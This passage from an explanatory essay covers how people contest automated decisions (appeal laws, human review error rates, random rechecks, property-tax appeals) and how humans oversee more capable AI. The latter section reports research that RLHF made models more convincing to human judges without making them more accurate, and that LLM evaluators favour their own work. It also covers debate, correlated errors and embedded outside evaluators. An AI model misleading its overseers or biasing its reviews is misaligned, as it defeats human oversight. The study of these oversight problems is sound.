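The gap is weak evidence of what access would do for people who lack it now. Stewart acknowledges that stronger cases may be more likely both to get evidence and to win, and that lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove. One person classified all the cases, and in borderline ones counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so the measure of access partly reflects the strength of the case. Even with full access, claimants lost all six cases against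 online platforms, because American law shields platforms from liability for what users post.

Stewart proposes a right to test the system after an adverse decision, without first going to court. A person would have 30 days to request access and could run up to 50 tests on the version of the model that decided their case. In one example, hiring software scores a 58-year-old woman at 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. She can then appeal, and the employer has to justify the difference.

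By Freiesleben and colleagues' standard, her test shows only that the model treats one of two similar candidates wrongly. Under Stewart's proposal, that is enough to move the burden of proof to the employer, which has the records and can investigate. The English presumption is meant to work in a similar way once a defendant raises a doubt. But Stewart would also give people the means to raise that doubt, and would hold missing records against the organisation that failed to keep them.

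### Trade secrets, gaming and cost

Companies can object that outsiders could use test results to copy a model or infer other people's private data. Stewart answers that tests would return scores without revealing the model's workings, and that 50 tests are too few to map the model. That may be true for one person, but 1,000 applicants who pooled their tests would have 50,000 results. Huang and Grote accept that protecting privacy requires a limit on tests, and that a lower limit makes it harder for people to find the evidence they need. A regulator or licensed representative could run the tests where the risk is serious, as Stewart suggests for fraud detection.

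Applicants might also learn which answers to fake. Running a test does not change the applicant's real file, and a lender can still ask for proof of income, so the danger is greatest where nobody checks the inputs. Huang and Grote add that well-off people are better placed to exploit this knowledge. Organisations could cheat too, by making the software behave better during tests than in real decisions, much as some carmakers did with emissions tests. Stewart proposes unannounced audits and penalties for this.

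The main objection to comparing models is cost, because the lender has to train several and check that each is accurate and fair. A lender could train 20 small credit models once and run them all on every applicant cheaply, but training 20 large language models would be too expensive for most organisations. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an organisation cannot support people's right to contest a decision, it may be questionable whether it should automate that decision. Their reply is reasonable for mortgages and welfare, but showing people their data and accepting further evidence would cost far less than training extra models, and would help people whom every model misjudges.

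Stewart expects few people to use a right to test, noting that 200 million American consumers file about 8 million credit disputes a year. Each dispute costs 5 to 10 dollars to handle, or 40 to 80 million dollars a year in total. But the cost per dispute may be low partly because the checking is shallow, in the way the lawsuit against Experian alleges. Examining the evidence properly would cost more.

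## Ways to correct errors: rights to review, and checks that need no complaint

Stewart's right to test a system is only a proposal. The rights that people have in December 2026, or will have soon, mostly offer information and a second look by a human being:

| Law | Notice and reasons | Human review | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Notice, and information about the logic involved | Yes, if the decision was solely automated | In force, with changes under negotiation |
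| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | No | Tied to high-risk rules with a changing timetable |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Information about the decision | Yes, if no person was meaningfully involved | In force |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Notice, and an explanation of an adverse outcome | Yes | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
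| California's privacy regulations | Notice beforehand, and an explanation on request | An opt-out or an appeal to a person | Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027 |
| Australia's automated decision-making bill | Openness about where agencies use automation | Yes, with an override for high-risk decisions | Not law |

Article 22, the provision at issue in the SCHUFA case, allows significant decisions to be fully automated only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the article. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's later article *The Digital Omnibus* reported that an early draft of the member states' joint position had dropped the change. The states agreed on their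 position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The original Article 22 still applies because the states have yet to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

The UK has already loosened its version. Organisations may now fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and provide human intervention on request.

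Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that rely on systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those for hiring or credit. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. According to Digital Policy Alert, EU lawmakers provisionally agreed in May 2026 on new dates for a related duty to tell people that such a system is in use. Article 86 may be of little use until the rules on high-risk systems apply.

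Colorado is moving away from checks on whole systems. Liu (2026) notes in *Fairness Drift* that the state's new law, signed in May 2026, drops the impact assessments in a 2024 act and focuses on notice, explanations and human review. California generally lets people opt out of automated decisions about matters such as loans and jobs, but a business need not offer the opt-out if it lets them appeal to someone with the authority to overturn the result.

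Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced the Australian bill on 7 September 2026. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it would set one standard for the whole federal government, whereas the bill on overrides in aged care covers a single program. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that Chaney's bill would carry out two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations, which the government accepted in 2023 but has not implemented.

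None of these laws guarantees a reversal, and an organisation can avoid several of them by having an employee take a meaningful part in the decision. Their practical value may be that they give people something easier to prove. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) analysed 43 disputes over AI systems in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, and advise challengers to rely on procedural rights rather than on technical arguments alone. Someone who never received a required notice can show this without knowing anything about the model.

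### When human review adds errors

Most of these laws assume that a human reviewer will improve decisions. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* disputes this, citing research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954 which found that adding human judgement to even a simple statistical tool tends to produce more mistakes.

Whether that happens depends on who asks for a review. Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 80 per cent of the wrong decisions they see, but also overturns 10 per cent of the right ones.

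| Who gets a review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Everybody | 40 | 95 | 105 |
| 30 people with wrong decisions and 20 with right ones | 24 | 2 | 28 |

Reviewing every decision doubles the number of errors, because the reviewer overturns some of the many right decisions, while reviewing only appeals nearly halves it. Review reduces errors as long as the share of appellants with wrong decisions exceeds b / (b + h), where h is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects and b is the share of right ones that the reviewer overturns. In this example, that threshold is 11 per cent.

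An appellant can also bring facts the model never had, such as a payslip, and a reviewer who sees the payslip is weighing new evidence rather than second-guessing a formula. The essay's other example, the high error rate of Michigan's investigators, is weaker because they were applying the same rules as the software, not hearing appeals.

### Who appeals a property valuation

The same essay warns that better-off people will use appeals more, and property tax records from Cook County, Illinois, support this claim. The county assessor estimates the value of every home in and around Chicago, now with a machine-learning model, and owners pay tax in proportion to that value. They can appeal the estimate to the assessor and then to a Board of Review.

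Liu examined 3.7 million annual valuations from 2021 to 2024. Owners appealed about 13 per cent of them to the assessor, and half of those appeals ended in a lower value. An owner whose home was valued at 2.7 times as much as another's was 6.5 percentage points more likely to appeal. When both appealed, the owner of the higher-valued home was 23 points more likely to win a reduction, and the average reduction was 3 points larger.

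The rule in the first section predicts part of this. Appeals reduced assessments by 4.6 per cent on average, counting those that failed. At Chicago's tax rate of about 1.7 per cent, that saves 155 dollars a year on a home valued at 200,000 dollars and 422 dollars on one valued at 543,000, for much the same paperwork.

Owners in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents were less likely to appeal and less likely to hire a representative, though those who did appeal won somewhat larger reductions. Cook County had long overvalued cheaper homes relative to expensive ones, so the owners with the most reason to appeal were probably among the least likely to do so. Liu could not observe which unappealed valuations were too high, and so could not count the errors that went uncorrected.

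A better valuation model helped owners of cheap homes in Chicago more than appeals did, and they didn't have to complain to benefit. When the assessor introduced it there in 2021, about half of the bias against cheaper homes disappeared, and the improvement was just as large after both rounds of appeals. The same model brought no detectable improvement when the assessor extended it to the northern and southern suburbs over the next two years.

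### What job seekers want from an appeal

People may want a right of appeal even if it corrects few errors. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected and which protections they offered.

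Having a person decide after seeing the AI's suggestions, rather than letting the AI decide alone, raised a system's chance of being chosen by 29 percentage points. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent had almost the same effect. A right to have a person re-examine a rejection added 16 points, an explanation and the option to choose human evaluation from the start each added 13, and an independent bias audit added 7.

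Wang and colleagues found that the value respondents placed on an appeal stayed nearly constant however accurate the system was, and their test ruled out a change of more than 5 points. If people wanted appeals only to correct errors, they should value an appeal more when errors are common. Suppose applicants expect appeals to reverse half of all wrongful rejections. Appeals would then spare 5 qualified applicants in 100 under the most accurate system and 15 under the least accurate. Judging by what respondents would give up for greater accuracy, an appeal should be worth about 14 points more under the least accurate system.

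They conclude that applicants may value the procedure partly for its own sake. But the descriptions did not say how well the appeals worked. Respondents who assumed that a careless company would run careless appeals would give similar answers. The choices were also hypothetical. In the earlier experiment with Facebook users, having an appeal did not make people feel that their posts were moderated more fairly.

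Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that accuracy alone cannot make people accept an automated system's authority, and that they also need reasons they can understand, a credible review, and remedies that correct the rules as well as individual outcomes. This is a good argument for keeping a right of appeal, even where audits would find more mistakes. Wang and colleagues' respondents cared least about the audit, the only protection offered that did not require applicants to act.

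### Designs that do not rely on individual complaints

Several designs help people who would never bring a dispute alone, or make it easier for them to bring one:

| Design | Barrier it lowers | Main cost | Where it has been tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rechecks | All three, for people in the sample | Investigators' time | American unemployment insurance |
| Burden of proof on the decider | Evidence | Some valid debts go uncollected | Michigan's recheck of fraud findings |
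| No collection during a dispute | Willingness | Late payment of valid debts | Michigan, during the recheck |
| One ruling applied to all similar cases | All three | Finding the cases, and some undeserved relief | Robodebt refunds and the Horizon convictions |
| Group claims | Willingness and evidence | Legal fees and years of delay | Robodebt and Horizon |
| Funded advocates | Evidence and willingness | Salaries | American legal aid |

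### Random rechecks of refused claims

The US Department of Labor's Denied Claims Accuracy programme checks refusals whether or not anyone has appealed. O’Rourke (2025), in *Workers Denied*, explains that it takes a random sample of refused unemployment claims in every state, with at least 150 cases a year in each of three categories. Investigators read the file, but they also conduct new interviews and collect new records. A U.S. Department of Labor letter of December 2025 shows that the sampling continues. The latest results that O'Rourke discusses are for 2023:

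| Reason for refusal | Refusals | Share that were improper | Improper refusals the agency had already resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little past income or work | 1.43 million | 11.3% | 13% |
| How the last job ended | 1.41 million | 11.1% | 2% |
| Other conditions, such as looking for work | 3.30 million | 12.9% | 10% |

These rates imply about 743,000 improper refusals. The agencies had resolved roughly 9 per cent of them by the time the investigators finished, and appeals would have reversed some of the others. In 45 per cent of the improper refusals over past income or work, staff could not have found the mistake by following normal procedures, so rereading the file would not have revealed it.

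Georgia wrongly refused 35 per cent of the sampled claims in that category, and incorrect wage records accounted for 98 per cent of the errors. A successful appeal by one worker would correct that worker's record but would not reveal how common the problem was.

But sampling leaves most mistakes in place. The investigators examined about 23,000 refusals nationally, so they would have found fewer than 3,000 improper ones. Even the workers in those cases did not always get paid, because some states have finality rules that prevent them from reopening an old decision, and some workers had stopped filing the weekly claims needed for payment. Rules of this kind probably explain why Georgia could not pay about three-quarters of the people it had wrongly refused in that category.

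A measurement of this quality needs relatively few staff. If each investigation took ten hours, 23,000 of them would occupy about 130 full-time staff, for a system that issued more than 6 million refusals. But the sample for any single state is small. With 150 cases and an error rate of 12 per cent, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to identify a state like Georgia but too large to detect a gradual decline.

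### Fifteen years of checks on veterans' appeals

Random checks can also achieve nothing. The Board of Veterans' Appeals decides disputes over benefits for American veterans. For nearly 15 years, it randomly selected between 5 and 10 per cent of its judges' draft decisions for review by a team of staff lawyers. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the decision before issuing it.

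*Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared checked and unchecked cases, using records of nearly 600,000 cases. Because cases were selected at random, the two groups should have differed only in whether they were checked. The checks had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed to the next court, or on how often that court reversed the decision or returned it to the Board.

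The likely reason is that the Board also used the checks to measure its own accuracy. It reported an accuracy rate of 91 to 95 per cent to Congress, and every error its lawyers recorded would have lowered that figure. According to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Ho works, the lawyers applied a very lenient definition of error. When veterans appealed decisions that the team had passed as error-free, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them. The Board's error rate across all its decisions may have been much lower, because veterans chose which ones to appeal, but the team was plainly missing problems that the court considered serious.

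GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later found that the Board still had not fully assessed the underlying causes of common errors. The unemployment programme is better designed in that its investigators look for new facts and it counts a refusal as improper if the worker was entitled to the money. State agencies carry out the investigations themselves, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Performance Management* page, so the programme has the same conflict of interest, but the agencies must follow federal rules.

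A recheck can also go out of date. Cook County revalues each home only every three years. In the southern suburbs, prices in the cheapest neighbourhoods nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, while those in the most expensive rose by about a quarter. The bias against cheaper homes therefore shrank by nearly a fifth before the assessor changed any valuations. An auditor who looked only once could credit or blame the model for changes caused by the housing market. Liu argues that audits should be timed to follow such price changes instead of the calendar.

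### Making the decider carry the doubt

A rule that the decider must prove its claim helps everyone whose records are missing, including people who never reply to a letter. But the decider will also lack proof of some valid debts. Suppose an agency claims 1,000 debts of 2,000 dollars each, 200 of them false, and can prove 700 of the 800 real ones. If it has to drop the rest, it gives up 200,000 dollars that people owe and spares others from paying 400,000 dollars that they don't. The agency can reduce its loss by getting better records, which is usually easier for an agency than for a former employee of a shop that has closed.

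The rule does little good if the decider can satisfy it with its own mistaken record. In the credit cases, a lender could "verify" a false debt by checking its own database. Georgia could likewise have used its wage records to support many of its wrong refusals. The decider needs to produce evidence from the original source, such as the employer's payroll.

Pausing collection until there is a ruling lets people keep their money, so they can afford to wait. At 5 per cent interest, collecting 2,000 dollars six months late costs the agency only 50 dollars. Some people will dispute valid debts to gain time, but the agency can discourage this by charging them that interest if they lose.

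For someone whose benefit or care has stopped, the equivalent of pausing collection is to continue the benefit or care until the dispute ends. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required states to hold a hearing before cutting off welfare payments. Continuing payments costs more than pausing collection, because people who lose may have spent money that the state cannot recover. A first-time applicant has no payments to continue, so the millions of people refused unemployment benefit on a first claim would still have to wait.

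### From one successful case to all the others

Australia's tribunal ruled against income averaging more than 400 times without stopping Robodebt, because each ruling covered only one person. When a tribunal rejects an agency's method, a rule could require the agency either to appeal promptly or to find and correct every decision that used the method. People who had never heard of the ruling would then benefit from it, and losing a case could cost the agency more than one refund.

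Correcting all affected cases together works best when the method is at fault and the agency's records show where it was used. The Horizon convictions were harder to correct this way because some sub-postmasters may have stolen money, and Parliament accepted that clearing everyone would clear them too. A ruling about one mistyped address does not apply to other cases.

Where no such rule exists, people can sue together. In the disputes that Pi and colleagues collected, public-interest groups often acted for people whose harm was too diffuse for any one of them to pursue. The groups coordinated related cases, went to regulators or brought class actions. Institutions responded by denying responsibility or harm, restricting the ways to object, defending the algorithm, withholding information or making late and limited concessions. Even successful challenges often won only partial or reversible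 changes, so Pi and colleagues advise campaigners to keep up the pressure while an institution carries out its promises. Because Pi and colleagues chose well-documented disputes, their collection cannot show how often group challenges succeed.

A court must still accept the group. Most of the people in *Ramirez* failed at this step, as did Michigan's claimants against the software companies. Fees can also use up the money recovered, as they did in the sub-postmasters' settlement.

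Funded advocates can help people before any lawsuit, while they are still wondering whether a letter is right. If an advocate costs 60,000 dollars a year and handles 200 cases, each case costs 300 dollars, which is reasonable for a disputed debt of 2,000 dollars but not for one of 100. An advocate who sees 50 similar letters may also notice a pattern that no single recipient could see. However, the funder can limit what advocates do about such a pattern. The US government has funded civil legal aid through the Legal Services Corporation since the 1970s, but since 1996 Congress has barred the offices the Corporation funds from bringing class actions.

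### Whether AI-written appeals will swamp reviewers

Software that writes appeals at almost no cost could overwhelm any system of individual review. In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 people appealed, and 28 errors remained after review. Suppose appeals become so easy that 45 of the 50 people with wrong decisions appeal, along with 600 of the 950 with right ones. Even if the reviewer stays as accurate with 13 times the workload, they correct 36 wrong decisions but wrongly overturn 60 right ones. That leaves 74 errors, compared with 50 if nobody could appeal. Review increases errors here because only 7 per cent of appellants have a wrong decision, and it reduces errors only when more than 11 per cent do.

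There is little evidence that this is already happening. KFF counted only about 5,900 appeals to independent reviewers from marketplace plans in 2024, though AI use has grown greatly since then. Complaints to the American consumer finance regulator doubled in 2025, but the increase does not show how many of them were written by AI.

Review queues can also grow because first decisions get worse. NOTUS's *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* reports that the number of veterans waiting for a senior reviewer to re-examine their claim has doubled since Donald Trump returned to office, while the Department of Veterans Affairs hurried to clear its backlog of first decisions. Such an agency can shorten the queue by making fewer mistakes, while discouraging appeals would only hide the mistakes.

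The additional appeals also include some from people with wrong decisions who did not appeal before. In the example, 45 of the 50 people with wrong decisions now appeal, instead of 30. In Cook County, if an appeal costs 250 dollars in time and fees, the owner who would save 422 dollars a year comes out ahead in the first year, but the owner who would save 155 does not. If it costs 20 dollars, both do.

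The danger in the example comes mainly from reviewers overturning 10 per cent of right decisions, perhaps because the letters are persuasive. If they relied on records instead of the letters and overturned only 2 per cent, they would add 12 errors instead of 60. That would leave 26 wrong decisions in total, slightly fewer than before appeals increased. Reviewers would still have more appeals to handle, but an agency could reduce the work by grouping appeals that allege the same fault. If 500 of the 645 letters object to the same calculation, one ruling on it would answer all 500.

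A deposit refunded only to people who win would discourage weak appeals, in line with Shavell's suggestion that the state charge a fee when appealing is too cheap. If the deposit is 30 dollars, someone with an 80 per cent chance of winning expects to lose 6 dollars, and someone with a 10 per cent chance expects to lose 27. But this works only if people can judge their chances, and 30 dollars is an obstacle for someone whose benefits have just stopped. Charging the organisation for each appeal it loses, as the EU's outside dispute bodies do with platforms, avoids that problem and gives the organisation a reason to get its first decisions right.

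## Disputing the outputs of more capable AI

The designs in the previous section depend on a reviewer who can recognise a mistake once they have the right records. For example, a payslip can show that a debt is false. But someone checking a long program or scientific analysis written by AI may have every relevant file and still be unable to tell whether the work is right, or may need so long to find out that checking isn't worth the time.

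The people who dispute such outputs are mostly overseers, meaning employees who use AI in their work, staff at the company that developed it and outside evaluators. Like someone disputing a debt, they need standing, evidence and a check that is worth the time it takes. They have standing if a person with the power to change or withdraw the output has to consider their objection. Their evidence might be the sources the AI used, a record of its steps or access to the model itself.

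### A reviewer with 40 hours

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 reports a week and 30 of them are wrong. A reviewer with 40 hours a week can check 20 reports if a full check takes two hours. An aid, such as a summary that links each claim to its source, could cut each check to six minutes, so the reviewer could check 400.

| Method | Reports checked | Wrong reports among them | Expected catch |
|---|---|---|---|
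| Full check | 20 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Six minutes with a reliable aid | 400 | 12 | 12 |
| Six minutes with an aid that hides half the errors | 400 | 12 | 6 |

With full checks, she finds nothing wrong in 54 per cent of weeks. She learns little from such a week, because 20 correct reports only rule out error rates above about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

Even with the flawed aid, she catches ten times as many errors as she would with full checks, but trusting the count would mislead her. From six errors in 400 reports, she would estimate 15 in every 1,000, when there are really 30, and the ones she misses may be the most serious. To test the aid, she could have a colleague mix in 40 reports with invented errors, which would take four hours to check. If she misses about half, she learns that the aid is making her miss many errors, though invented errors may be easier to spot than real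 ones.

The rule for disputes in the first section also works for checks. A check is worth making when

e × d × H > C,

where e is the chance that the report is wrong, d is the chance that the check reveals the error, H is the harm this would prevent and C is the cost of the check. At 60 dollars an hour, a full check costs 120 dollars and pays only if an error would do more than 4,000 dollars of harm. A six-minute check that misses half the errors pays above 400 dollars.

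If the system improves until only 3 reports in 1,000 are wrong, those thresholds rise tenfold, to $40,000 and $4,000. Overseers therefore have good reason to check a better system less. This is sensible when the remaining errors do little harm, but more capable systems also get more important work, where a single error can do more harm.

### Experiments on accepting wrong work

These calculations assume that a reviewer who examines a wrong report properly will see that it is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) gave an early reason to doubt this. Wen and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. They then gave people between three and ten minutes to judge the models' answers to reading questions and programming problems. The training made the models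 more convincing but no better at the tasks. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems. With a 24-point increase, the reviewer would accept about three more of the 12 wrong reports.

Those models are now old and the judges were in a hurry, but later experiments found similar behaviour in other settings. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a course on using AI, to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult sound advice from a chatbot, while the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9 per cent and the second 73.3. Since neither group worked without AI, part of the gap may come from the second group missing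 out on good advice rather than being misled by bad advice.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), participants solved reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Some worked alone, while others could discuss the puzzles with a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set up to be right or wrong. In the first experiment, when the chatbot was right, people with access to it were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone. When it was wrong, they were 15 points less accurate. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not eliminate the effect.

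On those figures, the chatbot raises average accuracy as long as it is right more than 37.5 per cent of the time, so relying on it can be reasonable. But when the chatbot was wrong and a check was needed, participants did worse than they would have done alone. An online puzzle experiment also has lower stakes than a medical decision or a software release, and people may take more care when a mistake would have consequences for them.

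A company could have another AI check all 1,000 reports, but language models tend to favour their own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4, then a leading model, tended to prefer its own summaries of news articles to those by people or other models. After further training, the models that were better at recognising their own writing also favoured it more.

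This is a problem for any appeal that an AI decides. If an employee objects to a model's analysis and submits a better one, an AI reviewer with this preference may reject it. The arrangement resembles a YouTube copyright dispute, in which the claimant rules on its own claim. The study tested only summaries by models that are now old, so the preference may be stronger or weaker in other work. A company can measure the preference by asking the AI reviewer to choose between pairs of analyses when experts have already established which is better. Using a different developer's model as the reviewer may also help, but only if the two models make different mistakes.

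### Proofs that a machine can check

Some answers are far easier to check than to find. Few people can work out in their heads which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 and 97 do.

Machine-checked proofs extend this advantage to long arguments. A person or an AI writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the wording is or who wrote the proof.

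A proof that a computer can check can save sceptics a lot of work. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after years of review the referees reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales and colleagues then wrote a version that a computer could check in full, described in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2017). This version took years to write, but a sceptic can now rerun the check without expertise in sphere packing or anyone's permission.

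A proof establishes only the statement its author wrote down. A formal proof about Robodebt's software might have shown that it always divided annual income by 26 correctly. The debts would still have been false, because the law required them to be based on what people had actually earned in each fortnight. Someone has to read the statement and decide whether it is the right one to prove. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, but it takes judgement that a proof checker cannot provide. A proof also relies on its input facts being true, so it would not have helped Ben, whose file contained another person's earnings.

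Formal methods could still help with decisions that follow fixed rules, such as benefit calculations. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes a programming language for legislation. Translating the French family benefit rules into this language exposed a bug in the official software. But no formal statement captures whether a patient is well enough to leave a nursing home.

### Debate

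Where no formal proof is possible, a second AI can help a person find the step worth checking. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two models argue for opposing answers before a human judge, with each trained to win. If pointing out a flaw is easier than hiding one, as the paper hypothesizes, honest argument becomes the best strategy.

Suppose a model adds up a ledger of 1,024 entries, and a second model says the total is wrong. The judge has the receipts, but comparing each one with its entry would take two minutes, or 34 hours for the whole ledger. The debate could run like this:

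1. The first model gives a subtotal for each half of the ledger, and the judge confirms that the two subtotals add up to the disputed total.
2. The second model says which half is wrong.
3. The first model splits that half into two and gives new subtotals, and the second model chooses again.
4. After ten rounds a single entry remains, and the judge compares it with the receipt.

If the total is wrong, at least one of the two subtotals must be wrong too, so a second model that knows the true figures can always trace the error to a wrong entry. If the total and all the subtotals are right, a false objection ends at a correct entry and fails. The judge spends two minutes checking one receipt and does ten simple additions, instead of working for 34 hours.

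Irving and colleagues tested a simple version of debate with pictures of handwritten digits. A program that saw only six pixels of a picture identified the digit 59 per cent of the time when the pixels were random, and 89 per cent of the time when two debaters had chosen them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges answered 88 per cent of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one.

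That is a large improvement, but these judges would have understood the text if they had seen it. Someone overseeing a more capable model may have the whole text and still not understand it. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker models as judges. Debate helped when the judge could not see the source text, but on questions where nothing was hidden, such as mathematics, the results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone.

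Debate also needs a second model that can find the flaw. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes arguments so long and tangled that neither side can say which step fails, even though the honest side can tell that the conclusion is wrong. If one step in 1,000 is faulty and the honest model has to guess, it will nearly always point the judge to a sound step and lose. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a partial solution, in which the second model assigns a probability to each part of the argument and does not have to locate the flaw. The method is guaranteed to work only if the argument's conclusion would survive small changes in those probabilities.

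Human judges can be swayed too. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) found that a chatbot was better than paid people at steering quiz-takers towards both right and wrong answers. Debate works only if persuasive skill helps the side with the truth more than the other side. It does in the ledger dispute, because a receipt settles the matter, but nothing comparable can settle a dispute about whether a research finding is important.

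The hardest errors to catch are those that both models make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when different companies had developed them. If a second model shares 12 of the 30 errors in the reviewer's 1,000 reports, it will not object to those 12, so debate can expose at most 18. The models' agreement would also make the 12 shared errors look more reliable than they are. Finding them would require fully checking randomly chosen reports, including reports that both models had approved.

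### Evaluators inside AI companies

Proofs and debate help people who can see an output and, if necessary, the evidence behind it. People outside an AI company often can't see how it trains, tests and uses its most capable models, and have to rely on the company's account. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, began letting outside evaluators work on their premises.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators therefore examine the material and publish their conclusions. The main partner is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Сизов's Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) gives the redaction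 terms and, like Anthropic, compares the evaluators to bank inspectors who work inside the largest banks.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers but also plans to publish. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in detail, and Apollo described its own in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and on social media.

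| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people | Six people for four months | A team that OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk staff have | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
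| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model designs | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto | What employees say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
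| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | Whether it thinks the redactions were justified | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Anthropic's evaluators have wider access, but its redactions have been extensive. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company had the right to redact any non-public information, not just information in a short list of categories. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers.

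That may be a good reason, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. Readers might have interpreted it differently, but they can't see it. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

Access to a private report still let METR correct an impression that outsiders could not have challenged. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. METR also read a private version of the same report, in which Anthropic expressed more doubt. Anthropic's central estimate there was a speedup just below 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it thought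 an overall figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement may not have been false, but only someone with the private report could see how uncertain it was.

OpenAI's programme has drawn more criticism because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that promise. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but agrees that the terms do not fulfil Altman's promise. Transluce itself does not consider its access comparable to an employee's. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single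 training run, the company's largest of its kind, though METR can set its own priorities within it.

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were already disputing the assessment's scope. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that other researchers warned the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain its working conditions publicly. Without that right, readers might have assumed that a report finding no problems covered everything Apollo set out to examine.

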